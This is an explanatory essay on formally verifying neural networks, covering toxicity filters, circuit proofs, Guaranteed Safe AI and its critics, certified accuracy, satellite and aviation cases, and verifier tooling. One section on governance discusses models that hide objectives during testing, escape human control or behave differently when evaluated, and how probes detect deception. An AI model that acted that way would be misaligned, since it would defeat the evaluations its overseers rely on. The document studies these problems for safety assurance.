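Many companies place a separate filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) built three such filters from existing language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and verified only the last step of each. That step takes a list of numbers x, which the filter has computed from the prompt, and computes a score from the weighted sum w·x + b. They checked whether this score exceeds the blocking threshold everywhere in a box around the numbers for known toxic texts. This is easy to check because interval bounds are exact for a single weighted sum.

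Every set of boxes failed verification at every threshold tried. Kezins and colleagues describe the failures as safety holes, but they can't turn a point in a box back into text. A corner may not correspond to any prompt, as with the boxes around embedded sentences. Even a successful proof would have left out many toxic texts. For the largest filter, a box fitted to 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23 of 100 others.

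Another approach is to extract and study a circuit, a small part of a network that seems to produce a certain behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a set of balls around chosen points. They give the network and the circuit the same input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. Circuits chosen by sampling lacked this guarantee, and tiny changes to the input could make them disagree with the network.

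These experiments used image classifiers. Even if the method scaled to language models, people would still have to interpret the circuit correctly, and a circuit can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a toy network combines signals so that two copies of the same signal cancel out. A circuit with one useful signal and two cancelling copies of another is correct, and removing any single part breaks it, so all three parts look essential even though removing both copies together changes nothing.

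### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of proofs. Its approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The property is therefore about outcomes instead of text. The world model serves as Jackson's description of the environment, made explicit so that people can examine it.

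Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbol systems, not physical outcomes. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and programming and software account for about 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

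He also doubts that anyone can build good enough world models for the threats that matter most. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, customers would have to know that the machine or chatbot they are using is the one the proof describes.

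One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one in the proposals. The proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce certain listed pathogens, or whether an AI chip works only in a permitted location. The first can be answered without simulating a human body, because ordinary software can compare a requested DNA sequence with a list. Dickson is also mistaken to suggest that the proposals mostly offer a guarantee of zero risk, since he quotes a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues write of keeping the risk below a conservative bound. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of that paper, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but still considers the effort worthwhile, because he expects the next decade to bring much more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are far better at mathematics.

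Hatfield-Dodds approaches the question as a software tester. He maintained Hypothesis, a widely used library that searches for inputs that make a program violate a stated property. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he describes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each gap between them is a source of error. He argues that a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. He supports verification as one method among several and approves of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't expect such software to replace general AI systems.

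He also thinks models have far too many weights for verification tools, and calls conclusions based on exact real numbers "completely irrelevant". The second claim is too strong, because a proved margin can absorb rounding errors. His point about size is better supported, since the only results described above for models with tens of billions of parameters come from running the models.

### How much of the risk a narrow property covers

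Dickson and the commenter agree on more than their tone suggests. Dickson accepts that verification can remove software bugs, and the commenter does not claim that anyone can simulate a human body. They disagree about whether a property narrow enough to prove can account for a large share of the risk.

Suppose 80 per cent of attempts to order dangerous DNA would involve sequences on a known list. A synthesiser that provably rejects those sequences would prevent 80 per cent of the attempts if nobody changed plan. But attackers can use an unlisted sequence, an older machine or several partial orders. If half of those blocked find another way, the synthesiser prevents only 40 per cent of the attempts. The share of risk from software bugs on a Mars lander is easier to estimate because bugs don't adapt to get around safeguards.

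A narrow property covers more of the possible harm when there are few other ways for the harm to happen. Young suggests physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. A limit on force covers every way the robot could crush someone, including ways no one has thought of. Text has no comparable limit, because a harmful idea can be expressed in countless ways and most of the harm happens after the conversation. Estimating how much a property covers requires the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends, so his proposal is both an alternative to proofs and a precondition for useful ones.

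Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA, was to be the largest public test of these ideas. Its first leader was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. One part of the programme was to build mathematical tools, and another, Technical Area 2, was to develop a general-purpose workflow for producing AI systems with guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists Technical Area 2 as cancelled.

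In November 2025, ARIA gave two reasons for the cancellation (ARIA, 2025). The programme would probably have selected none of the applicants for the next phase, and its leaders had come to expect that ordinary progress in AI would soon supply many of the capabilities that a dedicated team was meant to develop. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the approach fails, but the planned demonstration will not take place in that form. Since May 2026, ARIA has concentrated on the tools and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes an open-source toolkit that groups of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work. This resembles the use of AI that Hatfield-Dodds supports, and it avoids the hardest modelling problems because it verifies software.

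### What governance now asks for

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that such documents increasingly presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has only limited capability to cause catastrophe. No current method provides this evidence well. Most of the available evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model prompts and study its responses.

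Their central argument is that a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one, so testers can't tell the two apart from the record. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability. For hidden objectives and deception, they want evidence from inside the model as well, such as the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

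Simplified proofs would do better than sampling at detecting rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful response to a prompt once in 10,000 times, a hundred samples will probably miss it, while a search of the response tree may find it or show how much probability remains unresolved. Such proofs would not help against a model that responds differently to tests. If every response it could give to prompts that look like evaluations is harmless, a proof about those prompts will succeed even if the model is harmful on others. To exclude that harmful behaviour, a proof would have to cover the prompts that trigger it, and the evaluators do not know which those are.

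A proof about a language model's internal activations still depends on whether the formal property captures the requirement. A linear probe for deception has the same form as the last step of the filters that Kezins and colleagues verified, so a verifier could easily prove that the probe's score stays above a threshold throughout some region. But the verifier could not prove that a high score means deception, or that every deceptive response falls in the region. Researchers would have to support both claims with experiments on models whose objectives they already know.

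Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but evaluators cannot assume an answer is harmless because the chain is. In Wadhwa and colleagues' tests of two reasoning models, when the code drafted in the chain passed the security oracle, the final answer was still risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

Seth and Sankarapu find that independent evaluators usually see only a model's outputs. The method of Wadhwa and colleagues also requires the probability of each next token, and probes require the model's internal activations. Developers can run these checks on their own models, but outsiders can repeat them only if the weights are public or the developer grants access.

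## How to state and read a verification claim

A company that says it has "formally verified" its pedestrian detector may have proved that the car brakes in time, or only that small pixel changes do not affect the detector's output on a thousand photographs. Readers can tell the difference if the company states what the verifier checked and what else must be true for the claim to hold.

### What a claim has to state

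| Item | What to state | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Network and execution environment | The exact network the verifier analysed, and the number format, software and hardware that run it in use | The 32-bit network in release 4.2, running on the car's own processor |
| Input set | The formula for the set, and how the engineers chose the reference inputs | Changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value around 1,000 photographs of pedestrians, drawn at random from last year's recordings |
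| Output condition | The exact condition on the outputs | "Pedestrian" leads every other label by at least 0.02 |
| Results | Numbers proved, refuted and undecided, out of all inputs drawn | 700 proved, 180 refuted, 120 undecided |
| Verifier's guarantee | Whether proofs hold for exact arithmetic, for machine arithmetic or only with some probability | Sound for exact arithmetic |
| Linking assumptions | What else must be true for the requirement to follow | Camera noise stays within 2/255, and every altered photograph still shows a pedestrian |
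| Evidence | The support for each assumption | Laboratory measurements of the camera, and human checks of 200 altered photographs |

In this example, the verifier proved the property for 70 per cent of the photographs. Leaving out the undecided ones would raise that figure to 80 per cent. The true share is between 70 and 82 per cent, since the property could hold or fail for each undecided photograph.

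When a claim omits an item, a careful reader assumes the least favourable answer. If the claim doesn't include how the engineers chose the reference inputs, they may have picked easy ones. If a network is called "robust" with no mention of correct labels, it may give the same wrong label to every input in a verified region. A claim should include even the assumptions that lack evidence, so that readers know what to investigate.

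### A fault detector for satellites

In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) checked software that looks for faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the motor-driven discs that turn it. Losing a wheel can end a mission. The software should warn the ground station of a coming failure without raising too many false alarms.

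Its input is a series of measurements of a wheel's spin rate and friction. Ordinary code estimates how the friction changes over time and summarises the changes in two histograms. Two neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs, take the histograms as input. One outputs whether a fault called anomaly C is present and how urgent it is, from 1 to 3. The other does the same for anomaly D. Simple thresholds handle anomalies A and B.

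Longuet and colleagues wanted to prove that the software's answer stays the same when something disturbs the measurements. With the help of domain experts, they chose three kinds of random noise, a slowly growing sensor bias, a change of scale and missing data. But no tool they knew of could analyse the code that produces the histograms, so they used a substitute for each measurement series:

1. They applied the disturbance ten times, which gave ten altered series.
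2. They ran the ordinary code on these to get ten histograms.
3. For each bar of the histogram, they took the lowest and highest of the ten values. These limits define a box.
4. They used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to check whether the network gives every histogram in the box the original answer.

The last step is a real proof, and Marabou always reaches an answer on networks this small. The box, however, comes from a sample. The paper acknowledges that the box can miss histograms the disturbance could produce and include others it could not. The researchers settled on ten copies because a hundred made the box only about 2 per cent wider and took roughly nine times as long. Even so, in an eleventh random copy from the same process, the height of any given bar has up to a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the first ten.

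Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it can turn a series into any other series. The claim that "the answer stays the same for every disturbed series" is therefore false for any classifier that can give more than one answer. A usable claim has to be about probable disturbances.

The proofs succeeded more often under uniform noise than under Gaussian or Poisson noise of similar strength. Losing even half the measurements made little difference for most classes, but rescaling the signal by more than 2 per cent had a strong effect. In one case, with Gaussian noise of only 0.5 per cent, Marabou found a histogram in the box that changed the answer from C1 to C2. This does not yet confirm a fault in the software, because there may be no real series of measurements that produces this histogram.

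A wrong urgency level matters less than a missed warning, so the researchers also checked the weaker condition that the network reports the anomaly at some level, even if that level is wrong. The results improved for every disturbance, but under strong Poisson noise the share of anomalies that the network might miss still reached 100 per cent.

The reported rates leave out every series that the software misclassified to begin with. On the validation data, it correctly classified 79.7 per cent of the D2 series and mistook most of the rest for D3. A robustness rate of 100 per cent for D2 would therefore cover only about 80 per cent of such series. The verification also doesn't cover the thresholds, some of which the software applies before the networks. A disturbance that raises the average friction could therefore make the software report anomaly A without the series ever reaching a verified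 network.

A precise version of the claim would read, "For the stated share of correctly classified series, Marabou proved that the network gives the original answer for every histogram within the limits observed in ten disturbed copies." The main linking assumption is that other disturbed copies stay within those limits. The evidence for this is the comparison of ten copies with a hundred. The proof does not cover the data processing, the thresholds or the satellite's computer.

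The paper also has a result that does not depend on the ten copies. For three of the four possible answers about anomaly C, the researchers found conditions on the histogram that guarantee the answer. For C1, each bar must stay below a given height and a weighted sum of the bars must lie between 1.32 and 1.83. The range for the weighted sum excluded 11 per cent of the known C1 histograms. The researchers found no such conditions for C2 or for anomaly D. People can read these conditions, which is an advantage over patterns of active neurons. Someone who knows reaction wheels can judge whether a histogram that meets them really indicates anomaly C1.

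### What certified accuracy counts

Papers on image classifiers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout a ball of a given radius around the image. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent at a radius of 2/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 per cent. Another 17.5 per cent of its test images were therefore classified correctly but not certified, and the remaining 16.5 per cent were misclassified.

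| Test images | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a proof | 66.0% |
| Correct, without a proof | 17.5% |
| Wrong before any change | 16.5% |

The 17.5 per cent can include images with a counterexample and images on which the verifier ran out of time. The network is therefore right throughout the ball for between 66.0 and 83.5 per cent of images. Longuet and colleagues leave misclassified images out of the count, which here would turn the 66.0 per cent into 79 per cent.

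The headline "66 per cent certified accuracy" could be rewritten as "For 66.0 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, a verifier proved that the network, computed in exact arithmetic, gives the correct label to every version of the image in which no colour value changes by more than 2/255."

A claim about certified accuracy needs to state the radius. At a radius of zero, certified accuracy is ordinary accuracy. At 0.5, every ball contains the same grey image, so a network can be certified only on images whose label matches the one it gives that grey image. With ten equally common labels, no network's certified accuracy could exceed 10 per cent at that radius.

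Certified accuracy also does not give the probability that a certified answer is right. Suppose that, of every 100 images, a network classifies 66 correctly with a proof of robustness and 5 incorrectly, also with a proof of robustness. A system that checked robustness while running would certify all 71 answers, and about 7 per cent of them would be wrong. The system could not identify the wrong ones, because it would not have the correct labels.

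If a paper uses randomised smoothing instead, the claim has to say that the certificate covers a majority vote, and state the confidence.

### A proof as part of a safety argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians reliably enough on city streets", depends on narrower claims. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as a test result, a measurement or a proof. The case records the assumptions behind each step so that reviewers can challenge them.

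A robustness proof might support the narrower claim that camera noise does not make the detector miss a pedestrian. For a given image, this follows if four things are true:

- The detector recognises the pedestrian in the noise-free image.
- The label stays the same throughout the ball around that image.
- The camera's noise stays within the ball.
- The program in the car gives the same label as the verified network.

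Suppose the evidence shows that each of these four points holds for at least 99 per cent of the images in use. In the worst case, the exceptions all affect different images, and the claim about noise holds for only 96 per cent. Proving the second point for every image would raise this to 97 per cent. After that, only better evidence for the other three points would raise it further.

*Verification of the learned model*, an entry by Grese and Pasareanu in the University of York's practical guidance on assurance, describes several properties besides ordinary local robustness. Targeted robustness only rules out one particular wrong label. The entry's example is a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast, where a verifier might prove that no small change makes a fast driver appear slow. In a car that hands control back to the driver, making a slow driver appear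 fast is probably more dangerous, and the same check works with the labels exchanged. An engineer can thus choose the property to match a hazard identified in the assurance case. Sensitivity, another property, measures how far a single input can change before the answer does, which may reveal that a network depends too heavily on one sensor.

Grese and Pasareanu also describe a way to obtain larger verified regions. An algorithm groups the training data into clusters that each have one label, and a verifier finds how far from each cluster's centre the network's answer stays constant. They suggest that a running system could use these "safe regions" as guards, for example by trusting only inputs that fall inside one. As with any robustness proof, the assurance case still needs evidence that the network's answer in each region is correct.

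Aviation developers can organise such arguments around three Overarching Properties. They have to show that the behaviour they defined is what people need (intent), that the system behaves as defined (correctness) and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Paul, Prince and colleagues apply this approach to a system that helps align an aircraft with a runway, in a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. A verifier's proof is mainly evidence of correctness. If the verifier checked the wrong property, the fault lies in the argument for intent.

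### What standards and aviation guidance say

The international standard on formal methods for neural networks is Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which the British standards body BSI lists as current. The standard covers robustness, not safety as a whole, and calls the properties used to check robustness "proxy specifications" for changes in the environment. It also states that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples.

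The standard uses the term "stability" for an output that remains the same. A stability criterion must define at least the inputs, the outputs and the expected property, and it must hold over a whole domain, not just for a set of examples. A thousand proofs, each covering a small ball around one test photograph, therefore show that a network meets the criterion within those balls, but not for city streets. When engineers compare two networks, both must perform the same task, and the criterion must have the same domain and objective for each.

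The standard expects people to describe the domain by clear attributes. For a system that captures faces, these might include that the face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70 per cent of it is visible. Attributes like these are easier to compare with real conditions than a distance between lists of pixel values. But they do not give the verifier a formula, because somebody still has to define which images contain a face that is more than 70 per cent visible.

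The main document in European aviation is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Level 1 means AI that assists people, and Level 2 means AI that collaborates with them. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the guidance among documents that advocate formal methods as a means of compliance, a way of showing a regulator that a system meets an objective. They mention using formal methods to manage the learning process and to verify the trained model.

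EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace explored the idea in ForMuLA, a joint report published in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the report shows that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of certification objectives. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in airborne equipment, for maintenance on the ground. Some of the intended behaviour of such a network is easy to state. For example, more wear should never lengthen the estimated life.

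ForMuLA does not recommend particular tools, and EASA says that the scalability and applicability of formal methods need further development. In a presentation on the project, Cofer (2023) called formal methods an "anticipated" means of compliance.

The rules that would settle their role are unfinished. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA published a first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a discussion paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", with a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. But Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory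 guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives on matters such as the operational domain.

A joint European and American industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late or nearly late. Jahn (2025), in *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE (2026), the European body involved, still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report that month. An aircraft manufacturer can offer a proof as evidence today, but the manufacturer has to make its own case for how much the proof should count.

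### Tools that connect the property to the program

Engineers usually think in metres and commands, but a verifier takes a file of limits on scaled numbers. Each translation between the two can introduce mistakes. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) propose treating this as a programming language problem and proving each translation correct.

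The proof has three steps. For the braking network, the program might divide the distance by 100 before passing it to the network, then convert the network's scores into a command.

1. The network gives "brake" the higher score for every input from 0 up to 0.1.
2. Any network with this property, combined with the two conversions, returns "brake" for every distance from 0 up to 10 m.
3. Any component that does this makes the whole program apply the brakes whenever the sensor reports less than 10 m.

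Only the first step concerns a particular network, so engineers who retrain it can repeat that step and keep the other two proofs. Writing the conversion into the specification prevents mistakes such as mixing metres with scaled inputs, which made a proof vacuous in an earlier example. The proofs cover only what the sensor reports, so the sensor's accuracy remains a linking assumption.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the program's objects and the network's numbers the embedding gap. For example, a program may encode a yes-or-no input as 0 or 1, but verifiers usually allow any number between the two because treating each value as a separate case takes longer. They may then report a counterexample at 0.97, a value the program can never produce.

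A second mismatch, the implementation gap, lies between the network file and the running program. Engineers usually convert the network to a common format, ONNX, and most papers assume without saying so that a proof about the converted file applies to the original. But ONNX does not define its operations exactly, and its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence. The software that runs the file also rounds numbers, and it may merge layers or choose between several algorithms for the same operation. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study that found a 6 per cent difference in accuracy across whole image-recognition pipelines, including camera noise and image processing.

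A third mismatch can arise between training and verification. Engineers often train a network for the property they later verify, but the training program and the verifier may use different versions of that property, so a network can do well on the training version and still fail the verifier's. Vehicle, a specification language by some of the same researchers, generates both versions from one specification to address this.

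Even with a correct specification, a bug in the verifier can make the result wrong. The verifier Marabou can therefore produce a certificate with its proof, and a much simpler program can check that certificate. One such checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. Cordeiro and colleagues compared existing tools on five features, including exact definitions and checkable proofs. No tool had all five, and the competition winner, α,β-CROWN, had none.

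CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA-List, lets engineers write a property in the units they normally use. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on the ten standard properties for aircraft collision avoidance. One requires the score for doing nothing to be below 1,500 when a slow intruder is far away. The network uses scaled scores, in which 1,500 is about 3.99, which a pilot would not recognize. CAISAR accepts the original figure, adds the scaling to the network as extra operations and sends the result to existing verifiers.

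The extra operations caused problems for three verifiers. nnenum answered all ten queries in scaled units, but in original units it answered seven and crashed on the other three. PyRAT went from six answers within the time limit to two. Marabou's Python version answered four queries in original units, each time with a counterexample to a property that nnenum had proved. Alberti and colleagues reported an inconsistency between the two versions of Marabou to its developers and think that different number formats may explain one of the false counterexamples. A false counterexample is easy to detect, because running the network on it shows that the property holds there.

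CAISAR can also express properties of two networks together, but it depends on other tools to prove them. Every verifier ran out of time trying to determine whether two networks' outputs always stay within 0.125 of each other. A better language also can't fix a badly chosen property, such as the limit of 1,500, which does not stop the aircraft from turning.

### The dispute over false confidence

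Some critics fear that partial proofs could lead people to read "verified" as "safe" and drop other tests, and could lead researchers to work on whatever the tools can prove.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Alberti and colleagues argue that the field still centres on robustness, which fits the mix of queries in the verification competition. Researchers have also accepted some loss of performance to make networks easier to verify, as with the distance-estimating network for emergency braking.

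There are also signs that written claims go further than the proofs. Cordeiro and colleagues find the unstated assumption about the implementation in most verification papers. The satellite paper states the limits of its boxes, but its conclusion describes the results as "guarantees essential to the deployment" of such systems in space. A manager who read only that sentence might believe a proof covered the whole detector. None of this shows that anyone has been misled into deploying an unsafe system.

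Supporters answer that even a narrow proof can remove a whole class of errors. The best evidence comes from conventional software, where Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems they tested. For neural networks, Bak and Tran proved that fast aircraft never collide in their model when the network's inputs are rounded. Local robustness proofs remove a smaller class of errors, those caused by tiny changes to chosen inputs, and nobody has shown how many accidents this would prevent.

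The case for counterexamples is stronger because they are useful even if the property is far from the requirement, provided that somebody checks that they can occur. Bak and Tran's search found real collisions at speeds where random simulation had found none. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using counterexamples to retrain the network, which must then be checked for new errors.

Supporters also say that verification forces people to state their assumptions. It did so in the satellite project, where the researchers had to choose disturbances with experts and acknowledge that they could not analyse the data processing. But for a standard query about pixel changes, a team can copy the radius from an earlier paper and obtain a valid proof without asking how much the camera's noise varies.

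Researchers could test the worry about false confidence by giving two groups of safety engineers the same verification result and asking which further tests they would drop. One group would see the result as a headline percentage, and the other would see it with every item in the checklist. If the group that saw the percentage dropped more tests that cover real gaps in the proof, the wording would be part of the problem. If both groups dropped the same tests, better reporting would not be enough.
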